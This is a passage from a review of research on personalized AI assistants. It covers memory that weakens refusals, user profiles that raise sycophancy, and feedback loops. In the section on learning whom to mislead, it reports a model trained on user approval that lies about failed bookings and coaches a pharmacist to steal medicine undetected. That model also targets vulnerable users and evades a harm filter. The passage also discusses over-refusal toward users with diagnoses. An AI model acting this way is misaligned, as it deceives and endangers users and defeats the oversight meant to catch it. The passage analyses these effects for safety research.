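Every memory system raised the average for every model. The requests range from asking for the best way to end one's life to asking why the president is stupid, so the averages mix very different degrees of harm. But harmful responses also increased on serious topics. For GPT-4o, they rose from 5% to between 20% and 26% on financial crime, and from 5% to between 11% and 17% on self-harm.

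The two GPT models date from 2024 and the other three from 2025. Newer models may resist this better, but these results can't show whether they do.

Guo and colleagues call the effect "intent legitimation", meaning that personal context makes a harmful request look justified. In their example, a user called Audrey likes hiking, so the model treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires. To test this explanation, they added conversations about one of five themes, such as depression or money trouble, to some users' histories. Harmful responses increased mainly in categories related to the theme and stayed level or decreased in others.

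They conclude that the match between memory and request causes the problem, not the amount of memory. However, their appendix shows that the amount also matters. With GPT-4o-mini and a system called LDAgent, harmful responses rose from 23% with no memories to 25% with one and 31% with ten. Both findings could be correct, since retrieving more memories makes it more likely that one fits the request.

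Guo and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's internal activations. Without memories, the activations for a harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests. Adding memories moved them toward the activations for harmless requests. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the shift caused the model to comply.

The evidence is weaker for their claim that systems with more abstract memories, such as Mem0, reduce safety less. Mem0 had the smallest increase for four of the five models, but A-Mem, which they describe as storing detailed memories, had the smallest for GPT-4o. Mem0 may also have done better simply because it supplied less useful information. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about users' past conversations, a judge accepted 6% of its answers with Mem0 and 78% with another system, MemOS.

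When Guo and colleagues added a written description of the user's character to the memories, GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful responses rose from 28% to 34% with LDAgent and from 29% to 35% with MemOS.

The effect also differs between users. In a harder test, Guo and colleagues tailored harmful requests to each person's life. With MemOS, Qwen3-235B gave harmful responses to 41% of the requests written for Deborah, who has lost relatives and friends and relies on the assistant emotionally, and to 16% of those written for Evan, who mostly discusses daily routines. Without memories, the rates were 16% and 7%, so memory multiplied both by about two and a half. Guo and colleagues take the gap between the users as a sign that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk, but much of it comes from the requests themselves, because Deborah's drew more harmful responses even without memories.

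### Agreeing with the user

A profile can also make a model less likely to correct its user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) measured inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim when the situation calls for correction or doubt.

Their test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages written to get a model to agree with 953 invented people. If Ruth were one of them, she might claim that her years as a nurse prove that a herbal remedy cures back pain. Each message has a label showing whether the claim is valid. An automatic grader used these labels, and its judgments matched people's on about 92% of nearly 400 examples.

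Fourteen models answered each message with different text in front of it. A one-paragraph profile of the actual user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile's content.

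Previous conversation had a smaller effect than a profile. About 32,000 tokens of personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation was someone else's. The same length of unrelated mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. When this technical text came between the profile and the message, the increase from the profile shrank from 6.97 points to 2.42.

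The profile's effect was nearly the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes claims (6.94). A model that became more careful when an error would matter more should have shown a smaller increase for the high-stakes claims.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how much human feedback rewards agreement. They graded the answers in three public preference datasets for agreeableness. The preferred answer was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, a tie in agreeableness was the most common result. Much of the preference for agreeable answers came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true.

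The averages have some exceptions. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people in Chatbot Arena still preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. These figures also pool many people, so they don't show how much individuals vary. An average near zero could include some users who like flattery and others who dislike it, and a user embedding would capture that difference.

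Automated judges can also push a model toward agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because judges applying them were likely to reward agreement. They then trained a small Llama model on the resulting grades. Inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with rules that emphasized a value and 36.9% with rules that emphasized its opposite. The rule for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. This also matters for personalized training, because many of the experiments with user embeddings used language models to label preferences.

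### Profiles built from real conversations

Jain and colleagues used conversations with real people rather than invented ones like SycoDrift's. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each.

Jain and colleagues then asked five models about ten situations adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing. Each model answered under three conditions: without context, with a student's conversations in the prompt, and with a profile written from those conversations.

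| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the full conversations it summarized. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, but some long prompts made it produce gibberish, so Jain and colleagues excluded 38% of the students' conversations from its results. GPT 5.1 didn't become significantly more sycophantic with either the profile or the conversations.

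The contents of the profiles may explain only part of the increases. The prompt that introduced the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the details about the student. Conversations with no personal content also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

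This seems to conflict with SycoDrift, where the wrong person's profile had little effect. But each SycoDrift message was written for a particular person, so the right profile could support the claim in it. The Reddit situations had no connection to the students, so any sycophancy from the profile would have to come from a general change in how the model treats the user.

Jain and colleagues found that political answers depended more on how accurately the model inferred the user's politics. The students rated how well explanations of policy topics matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding conversations to the prompt didn't change the ratings significantly. But when a model's guess about a student's politics was very accurate, the match was between a quarter and half a point closer than when the model declined to guess.

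### Three costs in thirteen models

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested 13 models with a profile, with retrieved memories, with both and with neither, to separate the effects of the two. The profile listed ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and preferences. The memories were invented conversations that were related to the question's subject but didn't help answer it.

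It measured three drawbacks: mentioning personal details where they don't belong, such as in the answer to a mathematics problem; leaving out useful options; and sycophancy. To measure the omitted options, the researchers collected about 20 options for each of 100 advice questions from answers given to many different people. They had a language model mark the options that would help each person, then counted how many of those the person's own answers included. The table gives averages over the 13 models, and higher scores are better.

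| Measure | No context | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Including options useful to this person | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The profile worsened results more than the memories did on all three measures. Adding memories to a profile slightly improved the first score and slightly worsened the other two. Models varied most on irrelevant details, where, given a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.

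The sycophancy scores probably overstate the harm, because the judge measured how far each answer had moved from a general answer toward the user's preferences, and personalization is meant to cause some of that movement. Reversing the stated preference reversed the answer in 95% of cases, which is fine for a question about holidays but not for one about evidence.

The missing options are harder to defend, because the test counted only options that would have helped that person. The model also left out different options depending on attributes such as gender, age and physical health, in ways that followed social stereotypes. Ruth could not notice this, because she sees only the options the model gives her.

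Profiles also reduced accuracy on questions with fixed answers, but by less. In tests of three models on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, the largest drop was 4.3 percentage points.

### When knowing the user makes an answer safer

Other researchers argue that a model should know more about its user, because the same answer can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. Wu, Sun and colleagues give the example of someone who asks if it's selfish to want everything to stop sometimes (*Personalized Safety in LLMs*, 2025). A reply that wanting a pause isn't selfish suits a 27-year-old joking about stress at work, but it could be fatal for a 19-year-old who is considering suicide and worries about hurting his parents.

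Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 such scenarios about health, money, relationships and other parts of life. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Six models answered each question with and without a list of up to ten facts about the user, such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm. Evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit to the user's situation. The average score rose from 2.79 without the facts to 4.00 with them, an increase of 43%.

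The comparison favors the models that received facts about the user. As Wu and colleagues explain, the evaluators always saw the full description of the user, so they marked down the other models' answers for missing information those models hadn't received. That is still a failure from the user's point of view. But part of the increase in score reflects empathy and fit, and the score doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

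Few people reveal as much about themselves as PENGUIN includes. Wu and colleagues searched Reddit for posts that gave at least seven of the ten facts, and only 0.4% qualified. So they also built RAISE, a system that asks the user for the facts most likely to matter. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised scores by up to 31.6%. An assistant could get much of the benefit this way without keeping a permanent profile.

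*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tests refusals with U-SafeBench, a benchmark that pairs 1,507 requests with people for whom the answers could be dangerous, though the same answers would be safe for most others. In one case, a person with depression asks how much of a sleeping drug would be dangerous. In another, a convicted arsonist asks how to start a fire quickly.

Although the prompt described the user, eighteen models from 2024 or earlier refused an average of only 18.6% of these requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 64%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 7%. Three of the models were classifiers built to detect harmful content, and none of the three flagged more than 6%. The models did better when the profile mentioned a criminal record than when it mentioned an illness, refusing 43% of requests that might assist a crime but only 10% of those that threatened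 someone's physical health.

U-SafeBench treats refusal as the right response, which is debatable in some cases, such as that of a person with depression who wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. A model that refuses treats an adult with a diagnosis as less able to decide what to drink. Earlier tests found that models refused more harmless tasks when told the user had a mental health condition. The benchmark can't detect this over-caution, because In and colleagues measured helpfulness only by attributing the same requests to healthy people without criminal records.

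### Why context can help and harm

The requests in PS-Bench are harmful whoever makes them, so the model should refuse with or without memories, and personal details can only give it a bad reason to comply. U-SafeBench instead uses requests that are harmless for most people, so the model needs personal details to recognize the users for whom they are harmful.

In the painkiller question, facts in Ruth's profile can make the model's answer safer or less safe, even when they are true and relevant. If the profile mentions that she takes a blood thinner, the model can warn her about a dangerous combination that it would otherwise miss. If it mentions that she is a nurse, the model may assume she knows the risks and leave out the warning.

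The results on self-harm are harder to reconcile. PENGUIN found that knowing a user's emotional state improved answers, while PS-Bench found that memories made models more likely to give harmful responses. Differences in scoring could explain part of this. A warm reply that takes the person's circumstances into account could score highly for empathy and fit in PENGUIN, while a PS-Bench judge would look only for dangerous details. The form of the information may also matter. PENGUIN gives the model a list that can include a history of self-harm, which is a plain sign of danger, whereas PS-Bench gives it three scattered memories from which it must infer any warning.

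A model can give different people different warnings and still have consistent values if the warnings follow from one rule. Its values become inconsistent when a user's profile changes the rule, for example by making the model accept a false claim from a nurse that it would correct from anyone else.

### Filtering, reflecting and moving the profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an assistant might withhold the profile, or summarize it differently, when a question calls for factual correction. They didn't test this, but Hu and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding a step between retrieval and answering. The step either had the model judge which memories were relevant or compressed the memories into a shorter text.

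With GPT-4o-mini, the most helpful methods raised the score for avoiding overpersonalization by up to 20%, but some of them lowered the score on questions about users' past conversations by up to 8.5%. Other methods preserved the past-conversation score but raised the overpersonalization score by at most 6.7%. Every version was still much worse at avoiding overpersonalization than the model without memory. The test measured irrelevant details, repetition and sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether filtering would restore refusals.

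Relevance may also be the wrong criterion for a filter. In PS-Bench, the memories most relevant to the request did the most harm. For the painkiller question, a filter that kept only relevant facts about Ruth would keep both her blood thinner and her job. A better filter would have to predict how each fact would change the answer.

Guo and colleagues tried a reflection step. Before answering, a language model identifies memories that might make the request seem justified, then writes a short reminder not to use them that way. The memories stay in the prompt. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful responses, which was 23.1% with no memory.

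| Memory system | Before | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% |

With two of the systems, the rate fell below that of the model without any memory, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of the memories. It probably makes the model more cautious in general. The model's recall of past conversations barely changed with MemOS and MemU but got worse with A-Mem.

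That caution could keep some users from getting the response they need. Under the instructions for writing the reminder, a model should refuse to engage with expressions of hopelessness and may offer gentle redirection only after a clear refusal. The 19-year-old in PENGUIN's example would therefore get a refusal first, although Wu and colleagues think he needs someone to ask why he feels this way.

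Reflection also works better for some problems than for others. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* had models first consider whether they needed the profile and memories. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91. For GPT-5.4-mini, resistance to sycophancy rose from 20 to 48, far below the 99.5 it scored without context, and the share of useful options rose only from 39% to 45%. A model can easily avoid mentioning the user's age, but the profile may still influence which options it generates.

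In and colleagues used reflection for the opposite purpose, to make models pay more attention to the profile. The model first listed what it should avoid telling this user, then answered with the list in its context. Across the 15 models that could follow such instructions, the average refusal rate for requests that were unsafe for the user rose from 21% to 28%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 64% to 84%, and it became slightly more helpful to healthy users, but four of the 15 models refused less often.

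Moving the profile further from the question is a weaker idea. The SycoDrift results show that a profile has less influence when 32,000 tokens of other text follow it, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't propose this as a fix. Padding every prompt with that much text would take a lot of computation. It might also weaken the influence of useful facts, such as Ruth's blood thinner, an effect SycoDrift doesn't measure.

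The profile could instead go to a separate guard. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a system that builds a profile from the user's chat history and uses it to score the risk of each request from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, the guard allows the request, allows it with restrictions, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright. An auditor could test the guard separately from the model, as with a fixed filter.

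However, a guard that reads the profile could also wrongly accept a personal detail as justification for a harmful request. A provider could reduce this risk by checking each request twice, once with the profile and once without, and applying the stricter result. Ruth's job could then never get her an answer that the guard would refuse a stranger, while her use of a blood thinner could still trigger a warning. But because personal details could only make the guard stricter, people who disclose a diagnosis would probably have more of their ordinary requests refused.

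## Updating the model from each user's feedback

An assistant that keeps learning from Ruth's feedback also influences that feedback. Her stored data affects the next answer, the answer affects her reaction, and the system uses her reaction to update the data. If she gives a blunt answer a thumbs-up, the next one may be blunter, leaving her fewer chances to show that she sometimes prefers a gentle one.

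More feedback makes the system's estimate of Ruth's taste more accurate if her taste is fixed and she keeps comparing blunt answers with gentle ones. The estimate drifts if her taste changes with what she sees, or if the system shows her only one answer and treats her approval as a preference over answers she didn't see.

### How a mild taste can grow

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, treat a user's interest in an item as a number that changes each time the user sees the item. Their simplest rule is

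next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

where k sets how strongly the interest feeds on itself and b is a constant push.

This example uses invented numbers. The user who shows the model an essay with a broken argument starts with a weight w of 0.8 on agreeableness, and the model points out the flaw less than half the time once w passes 1. This user gets used to praise, so each update raises w by 5% (k = 0.05, b = 0). A second user also starts at 0.8 but has k = −0.2 and b = 0.18. The table shows how often the model would point out the flaw to each user when the training setting β is 0.5.

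| Updates | First user's w | Gets the correction | Second user's w | Gets the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.80 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.02 | 49% | 0.87 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 35% | 0.89 | 56% |
| 20 | 2.12 | 10% | 0.90 | 55% |

The interest grows exponentially when k is positive and settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0. For the second user, that value is 0.9. After one update the two users' weights are 0.84 and 0.82, so a provider could hardly tell from early data which kind of user it had.

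Jiang and colleagues also prove results for interests that change partly at random. They call an interest degenerate if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds every limit. For an item that the system keeps showing forever, this happens if the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. This condition is so mild that an interest that moved up or down on a coin flip, with no feedback at all, would meet it. In a second theorem, they prove that if each step is limited in size and very strong likes and dislikes tend to get stronger, the interest goes to one extreme and doesn't come back. Experiments are needed to determine whether real tastes behave that way.

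They then simulated a user choosing among 100 items, five at a time, for 5,000 steps. A click raised or lowered the user's interest in an item by up to 0.01, depending on the item, and ignoring the item had the opposite effect. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed both their recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. The fifth, which picked items at random, also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly.

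A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly caused faster drift than two that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little random noise to the exact recommender's choices sped up the drift by exposing items whose appeal grew quickly, and only larger amounts of noise slowed it down. The best remedies were to keep exploring and to keep adding new items, so that no single item was recommended forever.

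An assistant could explore by sometimes showing Ruth an answer based on the generic embedding alongside her personalized one and asking which she prefers. Adding new items is harder for an assistant to copy. A film service can replace old films with new ones, but an assistant can't drop agreeableness in the same way because every answer it gives is agreeable to some degree.

### Evidence from recommender systems

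A recommender can get more engagement by changing its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes. They compared a recommender trained to maximize immediate engagement with one trained to maximize engagement over a longer period.

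Carroll and colleagues scored the items that users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The last two scores are low when a recommender has changed users' tastes to match what it offers. The researchers then trained another version of the recommender on all three scores together, which penalizes such changes.

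| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but users ended up choosing content that would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The penalized version did better on the two scores it was trained on, as expected. The 30% drop in engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but a company might disagree.

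The penalty requires predicting how people would change. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories to infer tastes from choices, and a recommender trained with that model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the simulated users. But they built the simulation so that a recommender would score better by shifting users' tastes, so it shows that such shifts can happen, not how often they do. A provider could use the simpler part of this idea by saving Ruth's early embedding and checking how the answers she gets now would score under it. A low score would be a reason to ask her about the change, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

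Audits of real platforms show a gap between what people react to and what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets without knowing which list each one came from.

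Tweets selected by the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18.

Ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. So asking users what they want doesn't remove every bias, and an assistant that asked Ruth could still learn to tell her what she already believes. The audit covered only one point in time, so it shows a gap that could drive a feedback loop but not whether the loop occurs.

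In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and measured which values their feeds promoted. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30). The values that the ranking promoted tended to conflict slightly with users' own (−0.15), more so for Democrats than for Republicans.

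Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that fit a person's values, but replies did not, perhaps because people reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They suggest that users who argue with posts they dislike are then shown more of them, but the study covered only 961 reactions and did not include a causal test. An assistant that counted long conversations as success could make the same mistake with a user who keeps writing back to object.

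Experiments on people's attitudes have mostly found weaker effects than these loops would suggest. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others three did.

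The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points for liberals and fell by 12 for conservatives. Most effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment, which assigned some people to increasingly extreme videos, didn't change the overall conclusion. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so Liu and colleagues can't rule out effects from years of viewing or effects on small groups of vulnerable people. Milli and colleagues cite a longer study of Facebook and Instagram that also found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between parties, over periods of up to three months.

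It is reassuring that the viewers' views barely changed, but a recommender could still have misjudged them. Participants watched more videos from one side largely because the system offered more of them. A recommender that treated those choices as preferences would have recorded a stronger political taste. Ruth's user embedding could drift in the same way even if she doesn't change.

### Learning whom to mislead

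Language models trained on users' approval can learn to treat a few people very differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained one shared set of weights on all users' feedback, and in the main test of targeting, they put a short written description of the user before the user's message. They did not use user embeddings or private adapters.

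The experiments started from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with many simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies as the user would. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made the model more likely to give replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to give replies like those in the thumbs-down ones. The next round began with the updated model.

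Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also agreed with extreme political views and encouraged people who wanted permission to drink, gamble or steal. In one conversation, when a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medicine from work, the trained model called the plan clever and told her how to avoid notice.

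All the users in those tests rewarded bad answers, which isn't realistic, so Williams and colleagues reran the counseling conversations with a mix of users. Some users had descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage that group's harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

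The model learned to target vulnerable users even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In another test, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the descriptions differed only in saying that the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had when the descriptions mentioned gullibility. When both kinds of user started with identical text and the model could tell them apart only from the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

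This matters for user embeddings because they contain many such arbitrary cues. If some region of the embedding space happens to contain people who reward encouragement, pooled training could attach harmful behavior to that region, although no one has tested this. By contrast, Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained on feedback from paid labelers usually has no information about the particular labeler who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on labelers in general.

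The two remedies they tried did not reliably work:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into every round, up to 75% of the total. The model still encouraged harmful plans nearly as often, but it scored better on public safety tests.
- **Filtering the feedback.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before training. This often reduced harmful behavior. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter's instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors, and it still missed much of this.

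Filtering also failed in the counseling and political conversations. The filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, as intended, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that were left. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected this behavior because they average over ordinary prompts. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning first, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning wouldn't have reliably exposed the problem.

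The users were simulated, and some situations were contrived, such as a booking tool that always fails. The models date from 2024, though the effect also appeared in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only that a small minority of real people reward harmful answers. It seems likely that some people would, but the experiments can't show how strongly their feedback would affect a current commercial model, which also trains on many other signals.

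### Why training on approval increases agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made its model overly flattering. The company attributed the problem to giving short-term preference signals too much weight in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites this account and works out when training on preferences will make a model more sycophantic.

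Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Let m(agree) and m(correct) be the average of that multiplier over agreeing and correcting answers. The new chance of agreement is

0.2 × m(agree) / (0.2 × m(agree) + 0.8 × m(correct))

The probability of agreement is above 20% exactly when m(agree) is larger than m(correct). With multipliers of 3 and 2, for example, it rises to 27%. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, training in this idealized form can't introduce agreement, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

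When training is gentle, only the average rewards matter. When it is strong, a few very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and one in ten is flattering enough to earn 5. Agreement then earns less on average, 0.5 points. Gentle training (β = 10) lowers agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%, but strong training (β = 1) raises it to 59%. A developer who compared only the average rewards would expect agreement to fall in both cases.

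According to Shapira and colleagues, if labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and data is unlimited, the reward learned from their labels favors agreement on average exactly when the labelers do, as measured by their average log-odds of picking an agreeing answer over a correcting one. As evidence that labelers do favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

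To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

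Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answers. A labeler who shares the user's misconception will mark down a correction, and users who rate their own conversations always share it. If they are right, personalized training has a built-in disadvantage, because Ruth labels only her own conversations.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

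β × log(m(agree) / m(correct))

or zero if that is negative. In the example with β at 1 it comes to about 1.8 points, which brings agreement back to 20%. The penalty depends on the reward, so in a system with user embeddings it would have to be larger for users whose vectors favor flattery. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

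Another option is to train on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress toward their goals, instead of approval at the end of each turn. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer this as an optional mode. Such data is scarce and slow to arrive. A longer horizon also doesn't help by itself, since the recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained on long-term engagement changed its users more than the short-sighted one did. The proposal depends on replacing engagement with a better measure.

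### What a provider can reset

How far a provider can undo a feedback loop depends on which parameters were trained on the feedback. OpenAI could undo its flattering update by restoring an earlier version of the shared model. If each user had also had an embedding or adapter fitted to feedback on the flattering version, those would have remained after the rollback.

| Method | What feedback updates | How to reset it for Ruth | Whose feedback reaches her |
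|---|---|---|---|
| User embedding | Her vector, and often the shared weights and generic embedding | Replace her vector with the generic embedding | Everyone's, through the shared parts |
| Per-user fine-tuning | Her adapter, after another training run | Delete the adapter or restore an old copy | Only hers, unless the provider retrains the base model |
| User profile | The text, possibly after every conversation | Edit or delete the text | Only hers, unless the provider trains the model on feedback |

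A profile is the quickest to update, since systems like Mem0 rewrite their notes as conversations happen. A user embedding can be almost as quick to update if the shared parts stay fixed, as VPL and PReF allow. An adapter takes longer to train, so a provider would probably update adapters in batches.

A private adapter keeps Ruth's loop from affecting anyone else, but it may make the loop stronger for her. Williams and colleagues didn't test this, but they say in a footnote that they would expect the harmful effects in their study to get worse with separate adapters, because the training would fit each person more closely. This is plausible, since no other user's feedback would pull the adapter back toward ordinary behavior.

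With the other two methods, deleting Ruth's data may not undo the effects of her feedback. If the provider has also trained the shared weights on thumbs-up data, the effects of her feedback and other people's remain in those weights after her vector or profile is deleted. The test with identical opening text suggests that a model could recognize a vulnerable user from the conversation alone and go back to encouraging them, even if their profile is empty.

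## Reading what the system has stored about a user

Ruth can't correct what an assistant has learned about her unless she can find out what it is. She can read a profile in a minute, but a vector or an adapter is a list of unlabeled numbers. Researchers with the right data can still learn something about a person from those numbers.

### Why a single number has no fixed meaning

In the film example, Gus's second number, 1.0, meant that he likes escapist films. It had that meaning only because the example gave the axes names. A trained system could just as well use axes turned by some angle, as long as it turns them for users and films alike. One such rotation is

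(x, y) → (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y)

| | Before | After | Gus's predicted rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | (0.8, 1.0) | (−0.32, 1.24) | – |
| *Dumb and Dumber* | (0.7, 1.2) | (−0.54, 1.28) | 1.76 above the film's average |
| *The Color Purple* | (−1.0, −0.9) | (0.12, −1.34) | 1.70 below the film's average |

Gus's first number is now negative, but every prediction is the same. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves this for any model in which a final layer reads the embeddings. Let u be a user's embedding, w the weights that read it, and Q a rotation, which is a matrix with QQᵀ = I. Then

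(uQ)(Qᵀw) = u(QQᵀ)w = uw

A reward model that takes in Ruth's vector can compensate in the same way, because it first multiplies the vector by learned weights. Training doesn't favor any one set of axes, so the result depends partly on random starting values. If the provider retrains the whole system, all of Ruth's numbers can change while her answers stay the same, so a saved copy of her old vector is useful only with the old model.

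Some designs make a user's stored vector easier to interpret. P-RLHF puts its user vectors in the same space as the model's word vectors, so an auditor can compare the two. LoRe limits its user weights in a way that rules out most rotations, so each weight stays tied to one shared reward function, but someone still has to work out what that function rewards.

An auditor might instead look for users whose vectors resemble Ruth's. The usual measure of resemblance is the cosine. Rotating the axes doesn't change it, but stretching one does. Suppose a second user's vector is (1.0, −0.8). Its cosine with Gus's vector is 0, so the two users look unrelated. Doubling every user's first number and halving every film's first number leaves all predictions unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.59.

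Steck and colleagues (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this can make the cosines between learned vectors arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) responds that the problem comes from training that doesn't constrain the angles between vectors. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) finds the same freedom in models that learn from choices between pairs, where an extra training penalty removes the stretching but not the rotations.

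### What a classifier can recover from a vector

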